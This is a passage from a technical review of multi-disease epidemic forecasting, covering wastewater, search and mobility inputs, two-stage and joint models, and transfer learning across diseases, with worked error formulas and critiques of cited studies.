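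A 2026 successor, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, reports that adding a different indicator, influenza-like illness (ILI), to forecasts of influenza admissions reduced the error for nearly all the model types it compared. ILI partly measures the same illness and has a much longer record than admissions, so it is more likely to help than an unrelated data stream.

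*Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data* (2026) covers weekly ILI in Hubei province, China, from 2020 to 2023. Its extra inputs were weather and air quality, an index of Baidu searches for nine terms, travel into and out of the province, and the Oxford Stringency Index, which scores how strict a government's COVID-19 restrictions are. The models trained on the first 177 weeks and forecast the last 26. The table gives the average percentage error. The CNN-LSTM is an LSTM with an added stage that detects short patterns.

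| Model | ILI history only | + weather, travel and searches | + policy index as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.6% | 63.8% | 9.7% |
| CNN-LSTM | 9.2% | 138.5% | 27.9% |
| Random forest | 10.6% | 24.0% | 23.9% |

Adding the policy index cut the LSTM's error by 85%, a result highlighted in the paper, but this only returned the error to its level with ILI history alone. The index was zero in every test week because China had dropped its restrictions in January 2023. It could only have helped during training, by marking the years when restrictions suppressed influenza so that the model did not treat them as normal. Only about 20 training weeks came after the restrictions ended, which is very little data for learning normal influenza patterns.

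The paper's claim that the extra data improved forecasts is based on R², the share of variation that a forecast explains. When weather, travel and search data were added to the LSTM, its R² rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but its RMSE also rose, from 0.37 to 0.45. A higher RMSE always means a lower R² when forecasts are scored on the same weeks and the same scale. The two sets of scores must therefore differ in their weeks or their scale, so comparing them can't show that the extra inputs helped.

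Mobility data have an equally mixed record. Toutiaee and colleagues used a neural network with mobile-phone estimates of travel between US states to forecast national COVID-19 deaths. Its percentage error was 29% one day ahead and 34% a week ahead, compared with 16% and 20% for a regression on past deaths alone. The models differ in much more than mobility, so the gap mainly shows that travel data were not enough to make a weak model competitive.

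Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism-Disentangled Two-Stage Forecasting Framework*, forecast US respiratory admissions with two networks. A small recurrent network learned the ordinary seasonal pattern from 44 pre-pandemic weeks, and a second network used searches for "flu", "COVID-19" and "fever" to forecast how far admissions departed from that pattern. On the last 30% of the pandemic-era weeks, R² was 0.65 with one search term, 0.86 with two and 0.91 with three. Adding a fourth, "loss of smell", reduced it to 0.12.

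Li, Meng and colleagues conclude that three terms are best, but a collapse that large from one extra column looks more like unstable training on about 200 weeks of data. They also chose the best number using the test weeks. A separate analysis in the paper points the other way, since the RMSE fell in 11 of 12 cases when they removed each of the four terms in turn in three periods.

They then refitted the model every week and forecast one week ahead from August 2022 to November 2025, which is closer to real use. The model, which combined the searches with the baseline, had an MAE of 1.29 admissions per 100,000 people. This was worse than repeating last week's figure (0.78) or using a regression on the last six weeks (0.64).

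### Wastewater

People infected with SARS-CoV-2 shed the virus into sewage whether or not they take a test, and often before they are ill enough for hospital. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) compared the viral load at German treatment plants with hospital admissions from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The correlation was 0.81 with admissions on the same day and 0.86 with admissions eight days later. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the eight-day lead is uncertain.

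The models forecast admissions seven days ahead over 68 successive weeks. The best model, an ARIMA using admissions alone, had an average error of 4.8%, and adding wastewater data raised it to 5.4%. Wastewater data lowered the error from 8.5% to 6.6% for a random forest and from 8.7% to 7.3% for boosted trees, but both errors remained well above the plain ARIMA's. None of these differences was statistically significant.

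Other results are more encouraging. Adding wastewater data to past admissions improved forecasts of New York State's COVID-19 admissions for 2023–24 at every horizon, although results varied between counties. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a review, describes a model of COVID-19 cases that used wastewater and environmental data. The model beat a naive forecast by 21% at one site and by almost nothing at the other. Wastewater data seem most likely to help where hospital data are late, sparse or noisy. Germany's national admissions series, a seven-day average, may be late but is neither sparse nor noisy.

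The CDC's *Model overview* says that the agency's wastewater model estimates the unseen number of new infections and assumes that these produce both the hospital admissions and the virus in sewage. This differs from adding viral load to a regression as another predictor. The model gives each sewage catchment its own local epidemic, which it assumes resembles the wider one. It also has the delay between infection and admission built in, so it does not have to learn that delay from a few waves.

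Studies rarely test vaccination data as a separate input. The same review describes a random forest that forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions in 159 US counties from wastewater, hospital records, vaccination coverage, weather and measures of community vulnerability. A forecast that combines inputs in this way cannot show how much any one of them contributed.

### When the helper disease becomes redundant

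A helper disease and an external input can carry the same information. If RSV and influenza both rise in cold weather, RSV counts may help an influenza forecast only by showing that the weather has been cold.

For a linear regression, the overlap is easy to calculate. Take the part of influenza that its own past does not explain, and remove from RSV and from coldness whatever influenza's past explains in them. Let r₁ be the correlation of the unexplained part with RSV, r₂ its correlation with coldness, and ρ the correlation between RSV and coldness. Adding RSV to a model that already includes coldness removes this further share of the unexplained variance:

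(r₁ − ρr₂)² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the variation a model leaves unexplained has a correlation of r₁ = 0.4 with RSV and r₂ = 0.5 with coldness, and RSV and coldness have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 with each other. RSV alone removes 0.4² = 16% of the unexplained variance, much more than the error added by estimating one extra weight from two years of data. Coldness alone removes 25%. Together they still remove 25%, because r₁ − ρr₂ = 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so RSV adds only estimation error. If ρ were 0.3, adding RSV to coldness would remove another 7%.

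A study will report a 16% gain from RSV if it tests RSV before adding weather, but no gain if it adds weather first. It is more informative to fit four models: own history alone, own history with weather, own history with RSV, and all three together. Comparing the second model with the fourth shows whether RSV data are worth collecting when the model already includes weather.

The helper disease can become useful again at longer horizons. In this example, temperature helps only if the forecaster knows it, and nobody can predict it very accurately three weeks ahead. A current RSV count might then be the better guide, although past weather may already provide the same information about the season.

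Search data can also partly duplicate the case counts of other diseases, because people search for "fever" whether they have influenza, COVID-19 or RSV. The counts can still add information, though. When Ma and colleagues estimated current levels of influenza-like illness, adding COVID-19 cases to a model that already had search data cut its error by 11%.

The German wastewater results show that a redundant input can look like a strong predictor. The random forest's error was 6.7% with wastewater alone and 6.6% with admissions history as well. Wastewater was a good substitute for past admissions in that model but added nothing to the more accurate ARIMA model, as Radermacher and colleagues would expect of two measures of the same infections.

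### Inputs that stop or change meaning

External data usually come from an organisation that collects them for its own reasons and may stop collecting or sharing them at any time. Google ended its COVID-19 mobility reports in October 2022. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) cites work in which influenza-related tweets cut one-week forecast errors by about 30%, but notes that such a system needs continuous access to the platform's data.

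Suppose an influenza model adds 0.5 admissions for each point on a search index, and the index is at 80, so searches add 40 admissions to the forecast. If the feed stops and the software fills the gap with zero, the forecast drops by 40 although the epidemic has not changed. Deleting the search term does not fix the model, because the other weights were fitted alongside it. In the earlier influenza example, adding RSV roughly halved the weight on influenza's own rise. If the RSV feed then stopped and the forecaster only dropped its term, the weight on influenza's own rise would be far too small.

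A change in what an input measures is harder to notice than missing data, because the numbers keep arriving. If news coverage doubles a search index from 80 to 160, a model that adds one admission for every two index points will forecast 40 more admissions, even if no more people are ill. The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches. In the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness was about twice the CDC's figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

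The timing of searches can also shift. In Li, Meng and colleagues' data, "flu" searches peaked about a month after hospital admissions in the Delta wave of 2021 and about a month before them in the Omicron wave that followed. Those dates are uncertain by two to four weeks, because Google supplied only monthly figures for such a long period. Monthly figures also cause a separate problem, because a model trained on them would receive a different kind of series if it ran on weekly data.

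The relationship between viral load in wastewater and hospital admissions changes over time, for both biological and practical reasons. German admissions peaked in September 2022, but the viral load peaked in December 2023. By then the virus had new variants, more people had some immunity, and hospitals may have reported fewer of their COVID-19 patients. The number of treatment plants supplying data also varied, from 28 to 133. A model that kept using the 2022 ratio of admissions to viral load would have forecast far too many admissions in late 2023. Radermacher and colleagues refitted their model on the latest 70 days, which limits this error but leaves little data for estimating each weight.

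Forecasters can guard against missing or faulty external data by keeping a fitted model ready that uses only the disease's own history. *wastewater informed covid forecasting*, the documentation for a CDC forecasting system, describes using a model based on hospital admissions alone when a state has had no wastewater data for 90 days or its data look anomalous. If that model is also unreliable, the forecasters submit nothing for the state. They record each decision and the reason for it.

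## Forecasting the second disease first, or both together

Forecasters can use the latest available wastewater readings and search volumes, even if these arrive late. But some links between diseases depend on values that do not exist yet. For example, using the same-month link between influenza and colds in Glasgow to forecast next month's colds would require next month's influenza count. Direct forecasting avoids this problem by relating future colds to today's influenza count. Other options are to forecast influenza first and use that forecast as an input for colds (a two-stage forecast), or to forecast both diseases in one joint model.

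The helper forecast can sometimes be shorter than the target forecast. If the helper's effect takes L weeks to appear and its counts arrive d weeks late, a target forecast h weeks ahead needs a helper forecast that runs h − L + d weeks past the latest published count. For example, if RSV affects influenza after two weeks and RSV counts arrive one week late, a four-week influenza forecast needs a three-week RSV forecast. If the effect takes at least four weeks, as influenza's effect on later COVID-19 may, and the counts arrive on time, a four-week forecast needs no helper forecast.

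### What a poor helper forecast costs

Suppose the target's count y in the week being forecast is

y = m + b·x + e

Here m is the part that depends on the target's own past, x is the helper's count in the same week, b is the target's response to the helper, and e is noise with variance s². The forecaster does not know x, so the forecast uses an estimate x̂, which misses by u = x̂ − x. The target forecast is m + b·x̂, and its error is

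y − ŷ = (m + b·x + e) − (m + b·x̂) = e − b·u

If e and u are independent and u averages zero with variance v, the error variance is

s² + b²v

The helper's forecast error therefore adds b²v to s², the error variance that would remain even if the helper were known perfectly. Suppose b = 0.5, s² = 1, and an own-history model has an error variance of 1.5. The two-stage forecast has an error variance of 1.25 when v = 1, which is better than the own-history model, and 2 when v = 4, which is worse. The two models have equal error variance at v = 2, where 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5.

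That threshold arises because the target's past contains some information about the helper, even though the own-history model leaves the helper out. If influenza has been rising in a way that usually accompanies rising RSV, the model's forecast already allows for some RSV. Its error variance exceeds s² by 0.5, which is b² × 2, so its implicit estimate of RSV has an error variance of 2. An explicit RSV forecast improves on the own-history model only if its error variance is below 2.

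The formula assumes that the two errors are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the variance has an extra term, −2b times the covariance of e and u. For example, an early cold spell might raise influenza directly and also push RSV above its forecast. Both errors would then make the influenza forecast too low, and the variance would exceed s² + b²v. The formula also treats b as known. If b has a standard error of 0.2, each unit of v adds 0.29 to the variance instead of 0.25.

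Economists have long had the same difficulty, because they forecast sales or prices from variables such as national income that they must also forecast. Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, derived the standard error of a forecast whose future inputs are uncertain. Ashley proposed an index in 1983 for judging whether a forecast of an outside variable is accurate enough to be worth using as an input, and *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) adds three formal tests of it.

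Prediction intervals also have to be wider. With b = 0.5 and v = 4, the target's error has a standard deviation of 1.41. A forecaster who treated the helper forecast as exact would use 1, and the resulting 80% interval would contain the outcome only about 64% of the time. A simple remedy is to draw many possible curves from the helper's forecast distribution, run the target model on each, and take the quantiles of the pooled results.

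### When the helper forecast adds information

A helper forecast can be accurate and still add nothing. Suppose a linear equation forecasts RSV from its last two counts:

x̂(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 0.3·x(t−1)

and influenza next week depends on RSV next week:

y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + 0.5·x(t+1) + e

Putting the RSV forecast into the influenza equation gives

ŷ(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + 0.6·x(t) − 0.15·x(t−1)

This is the ordinary regression on past influenza and past RSV, which the forecaster could have fitted directly. The two-stage version uses no extra data. It differs only in requiring the weight on last week's RSV to be minus a quarter of the weight on this week's.

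The constraint can still be useful when the record is short, because the influenza data have to determine only b rather than one weight for each RSV lag. With two years of data and four RSV lags, the break-even formula for extra inputs implies that RSV has to cut the noise variance by about 1%, instead of 4%, to improve the forecast. But the constraint is wrong if influenza responds differently to a rise in RSV than to the RSV level, and only the direct regression can learn that difference.

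The helper forecast adds information if its model learned from data that the target model lacks. For example, if RSV has ten recorded winters and influenza admissions have two, the RSV model can learn from about 520 weeks how an RSV wave usually develops. It might also use wastewater, data from a region where the wave arrives earlier, or other teams' forecasts. A forecaster could put all of these directly into the influenza regression, but each would need its own weight, estimated from two winters.

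A transmission model of RSV is an intermediate case. It may use the same counts as the linear equation above, but it also assumes that the epidemic slows as people become immune. If that assumption is right, the model can forecast a peak while counts are still rising, which the linear equation would do badly.

### Training on counts, forecasting with forecasts

A common mistake is to fit the target model on the helper's observed counts and then run it on the helper's forecasts. The fitted weight is then too large, because the forecasts are noisier than the observed counts. The earlier example of a temperature outlook that overstated cold spells had the same fault.

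In the influenza example, b = 0.5 is the right weight for the observed RSV count. A forecast of RSV also varies because of its own errors, which don't affect influenza, so it should get a smaller weight. Suppose, as before, that RSV has a variance of 2 given influenza's own past, and that the helper's forecast error has variance v and is independent of the true RSV count. The best weight on the part of the RSV forecast that influenza's past does not already imply is then b × 2 ÷ (2 + v).

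| Variance of helper forecast's error (v) | Target's error variance with weight 0.5 | Best weight | Target's error variance with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

With the best weight, even the poor forecast in the last row gives a variance below the 1.5 from own history alone, ignoring the small error added by estimating one more weight. So the break-even at v = 2 applies only to a model that keeps the weight it learned from observed counts. A helper forecast that is already pulled towards the usual level needs less further shrinkage.

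Training the model on archived RSV forecasts gives the right weight for them without a formula. For each past forecast date, the RSV forecast issued that day replaces the observed count in the training table. Each horizon needs its own equation because RSV forecasts become less accurate further ahead. If no archive exists, the forecaster can create one by refitting the RSV model at each past date with only the data available then. The RSV model's fitted values for its own training weeks are unsuitable because they are closer to the truth than real forecasts.

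An archive of forecasts for US RSV admissions can cover at most three full winters, because the admissions series is only that long. If the RSV forecasters switch to a much better model, the weight learned from their old forecasts will be too small.

The same distinction matters in testing. An evaluator who uses the helper's true later counts would measure an error variance of 1.00 in every row of the table and report a gain of a third over the own-history model. No forecaster could achieve that gain, which is only an upper limit on what the helper could contribute.

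Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, measured the difference for one disease, using COVID-19 cases as the helper series for COVID-19 admissions. Earlier studies had found that cases lead admissions by only four to seven days, so a 14-day forecast depends on cases that nobody has reported yet. Meakin's team forecast daily admissions for groups of hospitals in England on 30 weekly dates from October 2020 to April 2021. One model was a regression on earlier cases. Another spread each day's cases over the following days according to the usual delay before admission. Both used published forecasts of cases in 174 local authorities.

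When Meakin and colleagues replaced the forecast cases with the cases that later occurred, the admissions forecasts improved, especially at longer horizons. The formula implies this, since v grows with distance. With real case forecasts, adding cases helped only in some places and weeks. Averaging the two case-based models with a model that used only past admissions gave the most accurate and consistent forecasts.

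The case forecasts sometimes failed completely. Meakin and colleagues replaced a local forecast with a simpler one if it was missing, or if the upper limit of its 90% interval exceeded either the area's population or 1,000 times the cases reported on the forecast date. A two-stage system needs checks like these because extreme errors in the first forecast otherwise carry through to the second.

Using the true later counts is sometimes justified. *Quantifying the impact of hospital catchment area definitions on hospital admissions forecasts* used them to compare ways of matching hospitals to the areas they serve, so that errors in the case forecasts would not obscure the comparison. It also ran the model with real-time case forecasts.

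### Forecasting the parts of a total

When the target is a total, such as ILI, each virus is part of the target. The two-stage forecast then adds up the forecasts of its parts. Pei and Shaman (2020), in *Aggregating forecasts of multiple respiratory pathogens supports more accurate forecasting*, did this for US ILI with six viruses or virus groups: influenza A/H1, A/H3 and B, RSV, and two groups of parainfluenza viruses. Their equation is

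ILI(t) = w₁·p₁(t) + … + w₆·p₆(t)

where p is the share of laboratory tests positive for each virus and w is its weight. They forecast the three influenza viruses with transmission models driven by humidity. For the other three, which keep a more regular season, they averaged past seasons that resembled the current one. They re-estimated the six weights every week and combined 1,000 simulated curves for each virus.

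The test covered 15 seasons between 1997 and 2014, for the whole country and nine regions. Compared with a model that treated ILI as a single disease, the six-virus forecast cut the average error by 31.9% one week ahead, 16.8% at two weeks and 3.3% at three, but did not reduce it at four. It also cut the error in peak timing by 22.9%.

Pei and Shaman also compared the forecasts by the probability each gave to a range within half a percentage point of the actual ILI level. The six-virus forecast did better at all four horizons, with a typical probability about 46% higher one week ahead and 38% higher four weeks ahead.

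Some of the short-term gain may not come from separating the viruses. A final step shifted each six-virus forecast by its error in the latest week, which substantially improved the near-term forecasts. This step needs no virus data, so a single-disease model could use it too. However, the six-virus forecast beat the comparison model even without any of these final adjustments. Removing any one virus made the forecast worse, and removing A/H3 worsened it the most. A/H3's estimated share of the six-virus total ranged from 0.2% in 2000–01 to 65.8% in 2003–04, so a single-disease model had to describe very different winters with one set of assumptions.

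Saha and colleagues found the reverse in South Carolina. In the 15-week winter test described earlier, one model of total admissions did better overall than the sum of three separate forecasts. They then ran a real-time test on the 16 weeks from 28 February to 13 June 2026. The table gives the MAE in weekly admissions for both tests.

| Weeks ahead | Winter: sum of three | Winter: model of the total | Winter: model of the total, uncorrected | Spring: sum of three | Spring: model of the total |
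|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 114 | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 229 | 42 | 38 |
| 3 | 206 | 184 | 289 | 64 | 33 |
| 4 | 218 | 156 | 291 | 43 | 22 |

In spring, the error of the model of the total was about 10% lower one week ahead, 12% lower two weeks ahead, and nearly 50% lower three and four weeks ahead. The real-time test is better evidence because Saha and colleagues fixed every setting beforehand.

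The "uncorrected" column gives the errors before a correction in which Saha and colleagues multiply the boosted trees' forecast by the ratio of past admissions to past forecasts, and then by a constant below 1. At four weeks this correction lowered the winter error from 291 to 156, a much larger change than the 61 admissions that separate the two approaches. Without it, the model of the total did worse than the corrected sum at every horizon. A seasonal regression on past total admissions alone did better than either at four weeks, with an MAE of 141.

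The study does not test a helper disease as an input. It also scores only single-number forecasts, over two periods that together cover less than one year.

The accuracy of a summed forecast depends partly on whether the errors in its component forecasts cancel. If three forecasts each have an error standard deviation of 30 admissions and the errors are independent, the sum has an error standard deviation of 52. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the sum's error standard deviation is 73. Holiday weeks can cause such correlation, since a hospital that reports late does so for every disease.

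The two studies also tested the sum under very different conditions. Pei and Shaman had 15 seasons of data, used models suited to each virus, and refitted their weights as the season went on. Saha and colleagues had about five years of training data, part of it reconstructed for RSV, and added their three forecasts without further adjustment. Forecasting the parts first seems to require enough data to forecast each part well.

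### Vector autoregression

A joint model treats every disease both as an input and as something to forecast.

The simplest joint model is the vector autoregression, which has one equation per disease. With one lag and two diseases, it might be

influenza(t+1) = 0.8·influenza(t) + 0.3·RSV(t)

RSV(t+1) = 0.9·RSV(t)

If there are 100 influenza admissions and 50 RSV admissions this week, the model forecasts 95 and 45 for next week. Applying the equations to those forecasts gives 0.8 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 89.5 influenza admissions in the second week. A single influenza equation would lack the future RSV count needed for this step, but the model forecasts it. The model is therefore a two-stage forecast in which both stages are linear and use the same lags. The limit described above also applies, because the RSV equation adds no data.

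The joint model may not change the forecast one week ahead. If every equation has the same lags and the forecaster fits them by least squares, the influenza equation is the same as a separate regression on past influenza and past RSV. The joint model also estimates the correlation between the two diseases' errors, which a hospital planning beds for both needs to work out how wide the interval for the total should be.

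A vector autoregression for k diseases with p lags has k²p lag weights and k constants. With four lags, that makes 18 parameters for two diseases, 39 for three and 333 for nine. With nine diseases, each equation has 36 inputs, the case in which two years of data gave a large overfitting penalty. The model also has k(k + 1)/2 error variances and covariances.

The number of parameters grows even faster when each series is a place. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes monthly tuberculosis counts from 31 Chinese provinces over 60 months. With one lag, each province's equation has 32 parameters to estimate from 59 months. With two lags, it has 63 parameters and only 58 usable months, so least squares has no unique solution. Craddock and colleagues' mpox model had this problem and needed the lasso to solve it.

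Series with many zeros cause another difficulty. If RSV is zero in every week of the training window, the data contain no information about its weight. Panja and colleagues left vector autoregression out of their comparison because long runs of zeros made its estimates unstable.

There is little evidence that vector autoregressions forecast one disease better by including another. The two that a team entered in the 2021–22 FluSight season improved with COVID-19 data but remained worse than repeating last week's count. Other models of this family are meant to estimate the links between pathogens rather than to forecast. *Estimation of temporal covariances in pathogen dynamics using Bayesian multivariate autoregressive models* does this by fitting several pathogens at once, with adjustments for season and patients' characteristics. A model can estimate these links well and still forecast no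 better than separate models.

### One neural network for several diseases

A neural network can share most of its weights between diseases. One set of layers turns the recent data into a hidden state, and a small output layer for each disease turns that state into a forecast. Training minimises the sum of the errors for all the diseases, so the shared layers have to learn patterns useful to each of them.

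Forecasting several diseases with one shared network can take far fewer weights than using separate networks. An LSTM with 16 hidden units and one input series has 1,152 weights, plus 17 for its output layer, so three separate networks have 3,507. One network that reads all three series has 1,280 shared weights and three output layers, for a total of 1,331. Having fewer weights matters when there are few seasons of training data. However, if influenza counts are ten times larger than RSV counts, influenza's squared errors are roughly a hundred times larger, and the shared network will mostly learn to forecast influenza unless the forecaster rescales the series.

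Farias, Silva and Araújo (2025), in *Multitask LSTM for Arboviral Outbreak Prediction Using Public Health Data*, trained one LSTM on dengue, chikungunya and Zika records from Recife, Brazil, covering 2017 to 2023. It forecasts case counts and classifies whether an outbreak is under way, using windows of 60, 90 or 120 days. They describe its performance as competitive across the diseases and tasks, but that doesn't establish that using one network for all three diseases helped. Testing this would require comparing it with three separate networks, with the same tuning and on the same dates.

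Some networks share weights without sharing data at forecast time. *Single Model for Influenza Forecasting of Multiple Countries by Multi-task Learning* (2021) uses the same recurrent layers for every country and gives each country its own output layers. Each training step uses a batch from one randomly chosen country. If the same design were applied to diseases instead of countries, RSV data would affect the influenza forecast only through the shared weights, and the current RSV count would not be an input. That would be pooled training rather than joint forecasting, which uses current data on one disease to help predict another.

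The DeepAR model in the Auckland study forecast every series it received, so it came closer to a fair test of a joint network. Adding the virus data did not consistently improve its forecasts.

### Coupled transmission models

A coupled transmission model simulates two epidemics in the same population and lets one change the other's spread. The model of RSV and human metapneumovirus (hMPV) by Howerton and colleagues moves people through four states for each virus: susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and immune. The rate at which susceptible people catch hMPV is

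β · r · (1 + c·I_RSV/N) · season(t) · I_hMPV/N

Here β is RSV's transmission rate, r scales it down for hMPV, and I/N is the share of the population infectious with each virus. The single number c describes the interaction, and its fitted value was −7.13. When 2% of people are infectious with RSV, hMPV's transmission falls by about 14%.

The link between RSV and hMPV uses one parameter, c, far fewer than a vector autoregression needs, but the estimate of c depends on the rest of the model. When Howerton and colleagues removed the stage in which people are infected but not yet infectious, c became −3.82, and the same amount of RSV reduced hMPV transmission by only 8%.

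Their model tracks each virus separately, which takes eight equations. Tracking combinations, such as people immune to one virus and infectious with the other, requires an equation for every pair of states. *The interactions of SARS-CoV-2 with co-circulating pathogens* (2022) does this for influenza A and SARS-CoV-2, with 4 × 4 = 16 equations. Three viruses would need 64 and six would need 4,096. One parameter sets how much influenza changes SARS-CoV-2's transmission. The model uses assumed values from 0.2 to 5 for it, so it explores how an interaction could affect the COVID-19 peak but does not estimate how strong the interaction is.

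Coupled models are most useful when conditions change. Howerton and colleagues' model predicted the post-pandemic waves in Scotland better than a model with independent viruses. But the simulation started in 2018 and represented the later restrictions with Google's mobility data, which nobody could have had in 2018. The result is evidence about the model's structure, but it probably overstates how well the model would have forecast in real time.

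They also simulated a worst case in which immunisation stops RSV from suppressing hMPV at all. In Scotland, the simulated hMPV peak came five weeks earlier and was 80% higher, although the yearly total rose by only 1.6%. A regression on past counts cannot reliably produce this forecast. If immunisation prevented severe RSV illness but not infection, RSV admissions would fall while RSV went on suppressing hMPV. A regression with a negative weight on RSV admissions would then wrongly forecast more hMPV.

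### Several diseases without a link

Many systems that cover several diseases do not connect them. The forecasting equations in New Zealand's 2025 winter programme, described earlier, have no term linking one virus to another. For each virus, new infections on a given day depend on that virus's own recent infections and its own reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. The assumed average time between one infection and the next is 3.3 days for SARS-CoV-2, 2.6 for influenza and 7.5 for RSV.

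The model's only joint element is within COVID-19, where it derives both cases and admissions from the same estimated curve of infections. The three viruses also share some settings, such as how quickly the reproduction number can change, which Plank and colleagues chose by eye to fit the data.

They scored forecasts made on 20 weekly dates between May and September 2025, each up to 28 days ahead. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the error of a whole forecast distribution, much as the WIS does, and calculated it on the logarithm of the counts. Lower scores are better, and the averages were 0.25 for COVID-19 cases, 0.39 for COVID-19 admissions, 0.32 for RSV and 0.45 for influenza. The 95% intervals were too wide, containing between 97.7% and 99.6% of the outcomes.

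Linking the viruses would have been hard with these data. The COVID-19 figures covered the whole country, while those for influenza and RSV came from four Auckland hospitals. COVID-19 and RSV both peaked around early July and influenza first peaked in late June, close to the school holidays of 28 June to 13 July. One winter of data is not enough to tell whether the viruses affected one another or the holidays affected all three.

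*An accurate hierarchical model to forecast diverse seasonal infectious diseases* applies one model design to US hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV. The model beat a baseline by 42% for COVID-19, 44% for influenza and 41% for RSV. These gains are not evidence that data on one disease improved the forecast of another.

The 40 datasets in EpiCastBench are "multivariate" because each follows one disease across several places, from 4 to 107. Twenty-one cover COVID-19, nine cover dengue, and the rest cover influenza, Zika, chikungunya, tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox. Panja and colleagues compared 15 types of model on them. Two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest typical errors, although simpler models such as boosted trees were competitive at short horizons. The ranking is useful for choosing a type of model, but the comparison doesn't test whether data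 on a second disease improves forecasts.

The collection's weekly counts of dengue, chikungunya and Zika from Colombia could support a small cross-disease test. The three series overlap only from August 2015 to July 2016, less than eleven months, so even a careful joint model would be trained on a single Zika epidemic.

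## Training on the histories of other diseases

A joint model of dengue, chikungunya and Zika in Colombia can train only on weeks when officials counted all three, and there are fewer than fifty such weeks. Pooled training avoids this limit because the model can learn from past epidemics of many diseases, in any country or decade, and use only the target disease's recent counts to forecast. It learns general patterns in epidemic curves from the other diseases, such as how much growth usually follows a given rise.

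### More rows instead of more columns

Pooling adds a helper disease's history to the training table as extra rows, whereas using the disease as an input adds columns. In the influenza example, fitting the own-history model to six weeks of one winter gave a weight of 1.4 on the latest weekly change. The RSV record from the same winter supplies seven more rows, each with RSV's latest change and its change over the next two weeks. The RSV rows alone give a weight of 1.26, and all thirteen rows give 1.35. The pooled forecast is therefore 150 + 1.35 × 40 = 204 admissions, close to the own-history forecast of 206.

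RSV's fall from 110 to 100 this winter doesn't affect that forecast, because the model doesn't use current RSV counts. With RSV as an input, the forecast was 160. A pooled model can't use an earlier turn in the other disease to predict one in the target disease, but it still works when the other disease's current counts are late or missing.

Extra rows don't add weights to estimate, so they avoid the cost that extra inputs impose. Their cost is bias, because influenza and RSV may truly follow different rules. Let V₁ be the variance of the weight estimated from influenza alone, V₂ the variance of the weight estimated from RSV alone, and δ the difference between the two true weights. If the two diseases have equally noisy data, least squares on the pooled rows averages the two estimates in proportion to their precision. The pooled weight is then expected to be closer to influenza's true weight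 if

δ² < V₁ + V₂

Suppose the influenza weight has a standard error of 0.4 and the RSV weight, estimated from a longer record, has a standard error of 0.1. Pooling helps if the true weights differ by less than √(0.16 + 0.01) = 0.41. When additional influenza seasons have reduced the influenza standard error to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.14. The same RSV data can therefore improve influenza forecasts in the first years of a surveillance system and make them worse later. The later harm is called negative transfer. Collecting more RSV data lowers the limit slightly, because it reduces V₂, the variance of the RSV estimate, and the pooled weight then depends more heavily on RSV.

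### Putting diseases on one scale

If one disease has thousands of cases a week and another has ten, a model trained on raw counts will mostly learn from the first. Beesley, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning using 66 Diseases for Disease Forecasting Applications*, divide each series by its latest value, or by a smoothed version of it. Influenza admissions of 110 and 150 become 0.73 and 1, and a forecast of 1.2 converts back to 180 admissions. The divisor is known on the forecast date, so no future information leaks into the forecast, as it would if the series were divided by a winter's eventual peak.

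Dividing by the latest count hides how large the counts were. Rises from 3 to 4 cases and from 300 to 400 both become 0.75 to 1. If cases occur independently, chance typically moves a count of 4 by about 2, or 50%, and a count of 400 by about 20, or 5%. The smaller rise may be due to chance alone, and a model needs another input to distinguish the two.

The influenza model *Flusion* rescales admissions by converting them to a rate per 100,000 people, taking the fourth root, and then adjusting for the typical size and average of each series. The fourth root compresses peaks, turning 16, 81 and 256 into 2, 3 and 4. Flusion also gives its boosted trees each series' data source, location and population as inputs, so the trees can treat series differently where the data support it.

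### Five ways to reuse a record

The simplest method is direct transfer, in which the forecaster trains a model on dengue and applies it unchanged to Zika. The model can therefore make forecasts from the first weeks of a new epidemic.

A neural network trained on one disease can be adapted to another with little data by retraining only its last layer. Roster, Connaughton and Rodrigues (2022), in *Forecasting new diseases in low-data settings using transfer learning*, used a network that takes nine past weeks as input and has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 32 units. With a single output, this network has 3,809 weights, but the new disease's data have to determine only the 33 in the last layer. The earlier layers summarise the nine weeks as they did for the old disease.

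Fine-tuning then adjusts every weight slightly. Roster and colleagues used a very small step size (0.00001) and ten passes through the data, which keeps the weights close to the values learned from the first disease. The effect resembles shrinking a model's weights towards zero, except that they shrink towards those earlier values instead.

TrAdaBoost fits a model to data from the old and new diseases together, gives less weight to the old-disease examples that the model forecasts badly, and fits it again. Roster and colleagues ran ten such rounds with a random forest, gradually reducing the influence of dengue outbreaks that developed differently from Zika.

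Nearest-match forecasting, or the method of analogues, searches a library of past counts for stretches similar to the latest few and forecasts from what happened next, without fitting an equation. Suppose weekly influenza admissions have been 50, 70, 90, 110 and 150, and the library contains a scarlet fever outbreak with counts of 10, 14, 18, 22, 30 and then 36. The two five-week stretches are identical when each is divided by its latest value. Scarlet fever rose by a fifth in the next week, so this match implies 180 influenza admissions. The version that Beesley and colleagues used compares the last five weeks with the library and takes the median outcome of up to 4,422 matches.

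### Dengue to Zika, and influenza to COVID-19

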